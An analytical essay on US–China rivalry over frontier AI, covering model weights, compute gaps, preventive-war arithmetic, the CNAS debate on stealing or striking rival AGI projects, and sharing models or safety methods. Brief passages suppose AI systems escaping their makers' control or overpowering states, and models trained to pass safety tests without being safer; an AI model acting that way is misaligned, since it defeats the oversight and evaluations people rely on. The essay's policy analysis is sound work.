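# Sharing, stealing or destroying a rival state's frontier AI: model weights, code and data centres in US–China strategy

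## What can be copied and what can be destroyed

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. By the measure of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese companies have followed some months behind. Strategists have begun to ask what either state could do if the other were about to take a decisive lead. The lagging state can accept its position or try to catch up. More drastically, it can obtain the leading state's model by agreement, steal it, covertly sabotage the project behind it, or destroy the computers that run it.

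American defence analysts now openly discuss stealing a rival's AI technology or stopping its development. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, considers what the United States should do if China is first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. It recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology, and running an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI.

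How well any of this could work depends on what an AI project is made of. Some of it is information that a thief can copy, and the rest is machinery that a bomb can destroy.

### Weights, code and compute

The core of a modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights or parameters. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Training produces the weights, which hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model without its maker's help. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) ran it on Nvidia chips in the cloud to test it.

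A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, and a single consumer hard drive holds several times that. Developers often store weights at two bytes each, which doubles the size. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), so it takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. The hard part is getting unthrottled access to the files. Once someone has that access, copying files of this size is trivial, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out.

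Code and methods are the software and know-how for training and running a model. The software is as easy to copy as the weights. The know-how is less clearly defined, and includes which data to use, which tricks make training cheaper, and which promising ideas failed. Much of it is in researchers' heads and leaks out informally. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, mentions blog posts about new techniques and talk at San Francisco house parties. The methods may well be more useful than the weights for building the next model, since the weights provide only the current one.

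Compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and power that serve them, cannot be copied. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and they needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. That 10-gigawatt figure probably understates the demand on the grid, because the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cover only the chips, and a whole AI data centre draws roughly twice as much.

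Replacing lost compute takes time. Epoch AI notes that a cluster can take weeks or months to install and get working even after the chips arrive. China would wait longer because it struggles to make good chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments block their sale to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the very generous assumption that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will make two million AI chips in 2026. Huawei would still produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips and cannot replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks.

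A trained model can be moved without the servers used to train it. In 2025, according to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases, each packed with 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it, leaving the servers behind.

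### Training and running

Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next word across a vast body of text, and the developer's system adjusts the weights slightly after each error. In post-training, the model attempts particular tasks, such as fixing software, and the system adjusts the weights according to how well it did. Running a model, known as inference, uses the weights without changing them. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips at once for weeks or months. Running one copy of the model takes far fewer, but a company with millions of users must run many copies.

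The line between training a model and running it has blurred, because post-training consists largely of running the model on practice tasks and grading the results. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026, while pre-training would fall from 67 percent to 7 percent. A state that steals finished weights avoids the cost of training them but still needs chips to run them. Because the same chips can generally do both jobs, losing them reduces a state's ability to train models as well as run them.

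If China copied an American model, it would gain the model's capabilities, but the American company would still have its own copy and could go on selling and improving it. Destroying a data centre would deprive the owner of time and computing capacity but teach the attacker nothing. The owner would lose the model itself only if every copy was in the building. Otherwise it could load a backup of the weights onto other chips, including rented ones in a third country. Even a training run interrupted by a strike would not be wholly lost, since developers save the weights at intervals and can resume from the last surviving copy.

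Each extra backup of a model's weights helps them survive a bombing but gives spies another copy to steal. A company that keeps its weights in a single vault makes theft harder, but could lose them permanently if that vault is destroyed.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Estimates of how far China lags start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Both Epoch AI and CAISI boil many benchmarks down to a single score with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the model answers correctly with probability

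p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties from the whole table of right and wrong answers, then measures the gap as the time since American models first had the ability that the best Chinese model has now.

CAISI, which is part of the US government, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, because it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, then eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models only two months old. The two estimates differ because they rely on different tests. On a mathematics contest for high-school students, V4 Pro matched OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.5 at 96 percent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI's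 ties to a rival government are a reason for some caution, but its estimate deserves more trust than DeepSeek's because it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and a developer cannot tune a model to questions it has never seen.

Other estimates are a little lower. Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the nearest American models and 6.1 months behind the longer trend. 80,000 Hours estimates six and a half months. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. "About six months" is a fair summary, give or take a month or two. Tom's Hardware adds that the gap could widen to nine months as Washington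 tightens the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and as American companies obstruct distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

Other reports give numbers that sound much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures measure differences in performance, so they do not contradict a lag of six months. A three-point gap can also hide a large difference in ability when a test is easy enough for every model to do well. On the mathematics contest in CAISI's table, a small, cheap model called GPT-5.4 mini came within three points of GPT-5.5, but across all the tests GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the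 odds of solving a given task.

Measuring the lag in months also has weaknesses. The lag is counted from public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. It also describes only past progress, and forecasts depend on whose trend one extends. scaling01 projects that China will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview between 8.6 and 11 months after its April 2026 release. The gap also varies by field, and a state worried about cyberattack would care more about the gap in cyber capabilities than about any overall score. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 reached on average step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

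### The gap in compute

The most quoted estimate of the compute gap comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, according to ChinaTalk. The institute estimates that the top American AI companies have access to roughly sixteen times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. It calculates from past trends that this advantage alone should put China about 13 months behind, but that distillation has made up half of that lag.

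The figure compares leading companies, though people often repeat it as a comparison between the two countries, as 80,000 Hours does. The national ratios are quite different. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States housed about three-quarters of the world's known AI cluster performance and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. In new production the ratio is about fifty to one, according to 80,000 Hours, largely because of American export controls. China makes up part of the shortfall by buying, renting and smuggling American chips. The company figure is probably the best guide to a race to train the next model, but the national stock would matter more in a war, when a government might commandeer every chip in the country.

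All of these numbers are uncertain, in large part because of smuggling. Epoch AI's ownership data exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all China's compute. Those figures imply a Chinese total of about 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents.

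### Equal weights, unequal power

Suppose that both states hold the same model, whether by theft or by treaty, and that one copy needs ten chips to run. The lagging state has 100,000 chips to spare and can run 10,000 copies. The leading state has sixteen times as many chips, 1.6 million, and can run 160,000 copies. If each copy does the work of one good engineer, the lagging state gains the equivalent of a large company's staff, and the leading state gains the equivalent of a fair-sized city's workforce. The leading state could use half its chips to train a better model and still run eight times as many copies as its rival. It could also use some of its advantage to make each copy work faster, by running it on more and better chips.

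The ratio of copies matches the ratio of compute only if both states devote the same share of their compute to running the model and use it equally well. With the national ratio of five to one instead of sixteen to one, the leader could run only five times as many copies. Sixteen times the copies will also rarely produce sixteen times the results, because many projects are held up by things that extra copies cannot speed up, such as a slow experiment or a factory. A stolen file would nearly make the two sides equal for purposes that need only a few copies, but most purposes need more. Theft could close the six-month gap between the models overnight, but it would not change the gap in compute. To reach parity in compute by destruction alone, the lagging state would have to destroy fifteen of every sixteen chips the leader has.

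### AGI and superintelligence

The models of late 2026 are valuable, but the case for drastic action mostly concerns models that do not exist yet. CNAS defines AGI as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. People who expect such systems soon tend to extrapolate from current trends. According to scaling01, the length of programming task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person, doubles about every four months. If that continued for two or three more years, AI could do work that now takes people months or years. The trend may not last, though, and programming is easier to measure than most work. CNAS does not judge whether or when AGI will arrive, but supposes that it is imminent or already here. It argues that even then, AGI's owner would not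 automatically dominate, because it would still have to find uses for AGI that work and are worth their cost. It also warns that AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight, in which case neither government could be sure whether the other had it.

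## Why a state that falls behind might act

### The CNAS report and its reception

*Superpowers and AGI* came out on 27 August 2026. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS. About a week after publication, several news outlets reported that Stokes wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centres.

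Stokes divides the path to AGI into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. The case for drastic action arises mainly in the middle two phases. When one state is on the cusp, the other might try to stop it from reaching AGI. Once one state has AGI, the other might try to steal or destroy the technology.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, cites Stokes's suggestion that a "laggard state" could sabotage its rival's AGI, either by getting people inside or by cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also defends theft, arguing that China has itself stolen American intellectual property. The last option is kinetic attack, meaning destruction by missiles or bombs. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent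 development of AGI* reports that Stokes calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to escalate. He considers strikes on the data centres that run a finished Chinese AGI, and strikes before China finishes building one.

Some of the headlines went further than Stokes did. TechRadar's presents bombing as his advice. CNAS's own summary does not mention bombing, and its closest recommendation is the exercise on intervention. Most of the nine recommendations are much milder, such as opening diplomatic channels on AI with China and tracking the inputs that an AGI project needs. Wilkins and TechRadar also write that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but he only assumes it for the sake of argument. Still, the headlines had some basis. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing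 what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He wants the government to be ready to decide about strikes, though he does not call for them.

It is unclear whether China is trying to win a race to AGI. Stokes considers four ways of interpreting Chinese policy and settles on a "messy" mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI industry as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. An American president who struck to stop China from winning might therefore be misreading what China was doing. But Stokes also thinks that China could make a surprise breakthrough, which would leave Washington little time to work out what was happening.

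William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a non-profit in Washington, objected that any strike on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He also thought it "the height of recklessness" to bomb a building because of what its owner might do with it later. The second objection would hold even if China had no nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to guess how the owner will use the data centre in future and also what it is used for now, since a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves a shopping website.

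The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded more angrily, calling the report highly inflammatory and saying that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It also stressed how close CNAS is to the American government, since one of its founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. The editorial shows that a rival can read a think tank's contingency planning as a government's intentions. It is not a statement of Chinese policy, however, and does not indicate how Beijing would respond to a strike.

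Global Times accused CNAS of suggesting a "preemptive strike", but the strike that Stokes considers is preventive. A pre-emptive attack is meant to stop an assault that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a future shift in power, when the other side may have no plan to attack anyone. Lawyers and allies are much more willing to excuse a pre-emptive attack.

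The same reasoning now applies more directly to China. Stokes imagines an America that has fallen behind, but in 2026 China is behind by about six months. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. Chinese planners could make the same calculation whether or not an attack would be justified.

### The logic of preventive war

A state has a reason to fight now if it expects to be much weaker later. Suppose two states disagree over something valuable, such as influence in a region, and both know that one of them will soon be far stronger. War is wasteful, so there should be some deal that both would prefer. The rising state can promise to keep treating its rival generously, but once it is strong, nothing forces it to keep that promise, and the rival knows this in advance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon of Stanford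 University gave the argument its best-known modern form in a 1995 article. It implies that two governments can end up at war even if they understand each other perfectly and neither is especially aggressive.

Simple arithmetic shows when the problem leads to war. Let the thing in dispute be worth 1 today and 1 again "tomorrow", meaning after the rival has become strong.

- If the lagging state fights today, it wins a share p1 and keeps that share in both periods, but it pays a cost c. Its total is 2p1 − c.
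- If it stays at peace, the most that the rival can offer today is the whole prize, worth 1. Tomorrow the rival will concede only p2, the share that the lagging state could win by fighting at that point. Its total is at most 1 + p2.

War therefore pays if

2p1 − c > 1 + p2.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow, and a war today would settle both. The lagging state could win 80 percent of the prize by fighting today but only 10 percent if it waited until tomorrow, and war would do it 0.2 of damage. Fighting today is worth 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, even if the rival concedes the whole prize today, so the lagging state fights. Now suppose the rival would retaliate with nuclear weapons, which raises the damage to 1. Fighting is then worth only 0.6, and the rival can keep the peace by offering half the prize today and a tenth tomorrow, which is worth the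 same.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation is heavily simplified. It treats each state as one person who knows all the figures. It also assumes that the prize can be split, that the rival does nothing to protect itself, and that war tomorrow would cost the lagging state nothing. If war tomorrow were also costly, the rival could offer less than p2 without provoking a war, which would make fighting today even more attractive to the lagging state.

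The example also gives tomorrow the same weight as today. If AGI would settle the balance of power for decades, tomorrow should count for much more. With ten times the weight on tomorrow, the lagging state would fight at any cost below 6.8, so the cost of 1 would be far too low to deter it. Most governments would surely put the cost of nuclear war well above 6.8 on this scale, but the example shows why deterrence weakens when leaders think everything is at stake.

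The most unrealistic assumption is that war reliably settles the matter. An attack on an AI project may fail, and the shift in power may never have been coming in the first place. Let q be the lagging state's confidence that its rival really is about to gain the advantage, and let s be the chance that an attack would prevent it. If the advantage is not coming, the lagging state will still be able to win p1 tomorrow. Working through the possibilities, an attack pays only if

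q × s > (1 − p1 + c) / (p1 − p2).

With the first set of numbers, the right-hand side is 0.4/0.7, or about 57 percent. A state that was 75 percent sure the advantage was coming and 75 percent sure its attack would work should hold back, because the two multiply to about 56 percent. With the nuclear cost of 1, the right-hand side is above 100 percent, so even a state certain of both should hold back.

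Both figures are likely to be low for AI, because a government may not be able to tell how close its rival is to AGI, and an attack that destroys chips may leave copies of the weights elsewhere. A covert operation has a smaller downside for the attacker. If the downside of sabotage were only 0.05, the threshold would fall to about 36 percent. That helps explain why Stokes ranks cyberattack as less dangerous than bombing, and why a cautious government might still be tempted by it.

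### Would AGI give a decisive advantage?

All of this depends on p2 being very low, which it would be only if reaching AGI first gave a state far more power than its rivals. People in the field call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets its holder achieve lasting dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this idea caught on in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, along with the ideas that AGI was imminent and that it would come suddenly. Some of the people involved had moved into government from research on existential risk. Together, the three ideas made a strong case for beating China almost regardless of the consequences, but the case is much weaker if any one of them is removed.

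The argument for a decisive advantage usually starts with AI that can do AI research. Each system could help build a better one, so a small lead would grow into a large one. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a state with a large enough lead could interfere with its rivals' AI projects. It could also build up an economic and industrial advantage and eventually turn that into a military one, perhaps with entirely new weapons. IAPS adds that the lagging state has reason to worry even if its rival fails to control the superintelligence, which could then overpower both countries. For China, an uncontrolled American superintelligence might be about as bad as one that Washington controlled.

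A rival's nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle to dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligent AI could remove it by using sensors to find the weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. In that case, Lawfare contributors write, the first nuclear state to get AGI would soon be the only nuclear state, and could demand tribute or annex territory. They are not convinced that this would happen, and think nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant.

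A lead might also matter for reasons that have little to do with war. In its discussion of who will lead in AI in 2028, Anthropic argues that dictatorships have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It therefore counts a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI among the greatest threats to a good outcome. The argument about repression is serious, but Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and has a commercial interest in American policies that hold them back. The argument also supports only part of what the case for preventive war needs. If China used AI to tighten its grip at home, that would be terrible for its citizens, but it would not alone make the United States unable to defend itself.

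Fearon, whose theory of war explains why a lagging state might attack, doubts that AGI would cause the shift in power that the theory requires. According to the summary of his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), edited by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he believes AGI will not enable a "splendid first strike", which would destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it could fire any, or a perfect defence against those that remain. He argues that both tasks are enormously complicated and cannot be rehearsed under real conditions. The defender can also make them harder cheaply, for example with decoys, random movements, computers isolated from outside networks, and other means of delivering a bomb. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would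 help small groups to make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

A disarming strike would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a state has 300 nuclear launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. At 99.9 percent reliability the chance is 74 percent, which still leaves about one chance in four that at least one launcher survives. A superintelligence might instead find a single flaw that disabled the whole arsenal at once, but the attacker would be risking its cities on a method it had never been able to test.

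Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at ordinary war. AGI might make better decisions than people and would certainly make faster ones, but he thinks both advantages are easy to overrate. Competent enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a gamble, though it looks like a triumph of planning. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AGI could have picked the best plan available, but it could not have removed the risk of failure.

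Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and even simple netting. Any system that gives one side a big advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AGI would need a constant supply of new machines. Weisiger expects AI to be most effective in cyberattacks, but notes that it cannot reliably break into a computer cut off from outside networks. Even winning battles does not always get a country what it wants, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

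Weisiger's evidence comes from wars in which no army had anything like a superintelligence, which is a weakness. He says that factories would limit how fast an army could replace its machines, but people who expect a decisive advantage think AI would transform the factories too. He also accepts that the gap between armies that use AI well and those that do not would grow, and cites the Iraq War as an example of what happens to an army unprepared for modern battle. A country several years behind might be in Iraq's position, but unlike Iraq it would still have nuclear weapons. Weisiger notes that these are easier to hide than to find, and that a single one getting through could do intolerable damage. His nuclear argument is the better one because it holds even if the two armies are far from equal.

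AGI would probably not put the United States or China at the other's mercy, at least while both keep nuclear forces that can survive an attack. It could still greatly shift power in disputes that neither would risk nuclear war over, such as those over trade, technology and influence in other countries. States do not usually start a war with a nuclear power to prevent such a loss.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than the facts. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, points out that fear of a disarming strike could drive a government to attack first even if such a strike were technically impossible. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, warns that although nuclear weapons normally deter war, a state may feel it must strike first if it thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. In the two-period example, a nuclear cost of 1 prevents war unless p2 is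 below −0.4, meaning that the state expects something worse than losing the whole prize. A government that expected to lose its deterrent, and with it any protection against conquest, might well expect such an outcome.

There is a little evidence that such beliefs affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a new AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Bypassing them would also exclude the people most likely to question whether the threat was real. Participants in an exercise do not bear the consequences of their advice, so this is weak evidence about what a president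 would do.

Washington has misjudged a rival's strength before. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) compares that episode with today and argues that people who think slowing American AI would let China win have misread what China can do. The estimates of the compute gap support him, since a country with a fraction of its rival's chips would struggle to overtake it suddenly. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should worry less about who gets to AGI first and concentrate on avoiding disaster along the way, partly by making its AI industry more resilient and learning to counter whatever AI-enabled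 forces a rival develops.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that governments know it, but argue that this makes racing for it a mistake. The rival will see the race as a threat to its survival and may go to war to stop it. Racing also makes it more likely that the winner will lose control of its own system, or that a few people in the winning country will gain too much power. They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it is confident that the other is doing the same, and not the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does.

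The argument is a good answer to people who want to race because they think the winner takes everything, but a weaker one to people who expect to win before the rival notices or can react. It also requires some way for each side to check on the other, because the two states don't trust each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds something similar in a set of mathematical games, where dangers that both states share can create the conditions for cooperation.

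### Does a larger lead invite attack?

If falling behind gives a state a reason to attack, a larger lead seems more dangerous for the leader. This is roughly the view behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable each other's projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes MAIM's proponents as saying that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". The scenario that IAPS describes suggests instead that a larger lead could make the leader safer. If the lead lets a state interfere with its rival's AI and build up its own forces, the rival will eventually lose the means to respond.

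Both can be right at different times. The table applies the two-period calculation to three stages of a growing lead, with the cost of war fixed at 0.2.

| Stage of the lead | p1 | p2 | War is worth | Peace is worth at most | Does war pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, and likely to stay small | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | No |
| About to become decisive | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Already close to decisive | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | No |

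The danger is greatest in the middle, when the lagging state can still act but expects that it soon won't be able to. This corresponds to the second of Stokes's phases, in which one state is on the cusp of AGI. Once the lead is large, the lagging state has less to gain from fighting. Its present strength (p1) also counts twice, because it would keep later whatever it won now. If p1 falls by 0.1, the value of war falls by 0.2, while the same fall in its future strength (p2) lowers the value of peace by only 0.1.

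A leader must pass through the middle row to reach the last one, unless it moves so fast or so secretly that its rival has no time to react. If the length of programming tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, a six-month lead would let the leader's models complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival's. A one-year lead would make that 8 times, and a two-year lead 64 times. Nobody knows which of these gaps, if any, would be decisive. But a government that set out to stretch a six-month lead to two years would be relying on its rival not to act during the long period in which the gap widened.

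Kreps and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether going faster would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the dangerous time is the long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other has, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. Openness would help if it showed a worried government that its rival was nowhere near a decisive lead, but if the rival was close, openness would confirm the government's worst fears and raise q in the formula. Haste makes matters worse in either case, because leaders who have days to decide cannot check much. Brundage's argument is stronger unless somebody can explain how a race would become more open as it got faster.

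A leader worried about attack could also improve its rival's prospects. In the example where war costs 0.2, the lagging state stops wanting to fight once p2 reaches 0.4. Promising to share the benefits of AGI later would not achieve this, because the leader could break the promise once it was strong. Handing over a copy of the model now would be more convincing, because the leader could not take it back. How much this would raise p2 depends on how many chips the rival has to run the model.

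## Sharing weights and code with a rival

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have offered the other its frontier weights, though outsiders could hardly rule out a secret offer. American policy mostly opposes such sharing. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips, according to CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026). CNAS's report on AGI recommends that American resources and technology not aid China's AI development at all. China's premier, Li Qiang, said in July 2025 that his country was willing to share its AI experience and products, but he mainly had developing countries in mind.

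A leading state might still share its model to remove its rival's reason to attack. A rival with a copy, and enough chips to run it, would have less to fear from waiting.

The leader could also offer the model in exchange for an agreement. In the nuclear version of the two-period example, the leader could keep the peace by conceding 0.5 today and 0.1 tomorrow. If a copy of the model raised the lagging state's share tomorrow to 0.4, that state should accept 0.2 today instead of 0.5. The leader could therefore ask for concessions worth 0.3 in return for the model, perhaps on trade or on inspections of data centres. It has to agree the terms before handing over the model, because afterwards the lagging state has no reason to make the concessions.

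A third motive is safety. A Chinese system that escaped its makers' control would endanger Americans too, so the United States has an interest in China knowing how to prevent such an escape.

### Stimson's proposal of 1945

The United States faced a similar choice when it alone had the atomic bomb. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, urged a direct approach to the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb. In July he had wanted to go slowly until Moscow introduced constitutional reforms, but by September he had decided that demanding internal change would cause resentment and make such change less likely.

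He expected an Anglo-American monopoly to drive the Soviet Union into a desperate, secret arms race, and thought that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust. He guessed the Soviets would need four to twenty years to build a bomb, and thought the exact date mattered much less than whether they were willing partners by then. He admitted he was gambling on their good faith and that they might get the bomb a little sooner as a result.

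Stimson proposed giving away less than the word "sharing" suggests. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would put its existing bombs in storage, and none of the three would use one in war unless all three consented. They might also exchange the benefits of civilian atomic energy. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported the plan, but most politicians did not. According to a Department of Energy history, the Secretary of the Navy called the bomb "the property of the American people". In polls that September, about 70 percent of the public and over 90 percent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Truman told Stimson he agreed with him, but in October he proposed starting talks with Britain and Canada and did not mention the Soviet Union.

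The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, at the early end of Stimson's range. Secrecy had not delayed it much, partly because Soviet spies had obtained the American design. But Stimson was probably too hopeful about what approaching the Soviets could achieve. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, before Stimson wrote, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

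Stimson's reasoning about what a country loses by sharing applies quite well to AI. If China is about six months behind, giving it today's best American model would move it forward by about six months. The US would lose little if its lead has little military value, but a great deal if the lead would become decisive during those months.

### Sharing safety methods

The least a leader could share is its safety methods, while keeping its weights and code. These methods include tests for dangerous abilities, techniques for training a model to refuse harmful requests, and ways to detect misbehaviour. The rival would have fewer accidents. It might also gain some capability, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful. The leader could stop sharing new methods at any time, but the rival would keep those it already had.

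Either side could cheat. The rival might ignore the methods, or train its models to pass the tests without making them safer. The leader might keep its best methods to itself. Neither would lose much if the other cheated, so this kind of sharing is easy to start.

American officials once did something similar with nuclear weapons. Around 1960 many American bombs were at allied bases in Europe. Inspectors reportedly found a loaded aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry to stop him from taking off. Weapons laboratories developed coded locks (permissive action links), which keep a bomb from working without the right code. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision in June 1962 to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces. American officials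 then talked about the locks in public, by most accounts partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would fit its own.

The United States stood to gain if locks on Soviet nuclear weapons made it harder for a rogue officer to fire one, and it shared only the idea with the Soviet Union. Even now, little about how the locks work is public. AI safety methods are harder to separate from capability because, unlike a lock on a bomb, they can also make the system more powerful. The United States was also slow to install its own locks, and twelve years after Kennedy's order, many of its tactical nuclear weapons still had none. A rival that hears of a good AI safety method may be just as slow to adopt it.

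Governments that trust each other already cooperate on AI safety. According to *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), Britain and the United States agreed that their AI safety institutes would work together on testing models, and in 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to create a network of such institutes. China did not sign that agreement, and some of the work would be hard to share with a rival anyway. Zelikow and colleagues compare this work to vaccine research, in which scientists sometimes have to develop the pathogen they want to stop.

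### Access to a hosted model

The leader could go further and let its rival use a model that stays on the leader's own servers. Chinese scientists could send it questions and get answers without holding the weights. They could use it for medical research, for example, and see how capable it was. The leader could limit the number of questions, refuse any about weapons or hacking, keep a record of the rest, and cut off access at any time. Even this limited access would be a change, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China.

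Hosted access would do little to reassure a frightened rival, because the leader keeps so much control. China would expect to lose access in a crisis, when it needed the model most, so its future prospects would hardly improve. Washington would also see every question China asked, so China's army would not use the model to plan the country's defence.

The rival could cheat by using front companies to hide who was asking, or by saving the model's answers for distillation. The leader could supply a weaker model than it had promised. The rival might detect this by testing the model, but it could not tell whether the leader had a better one on another server.

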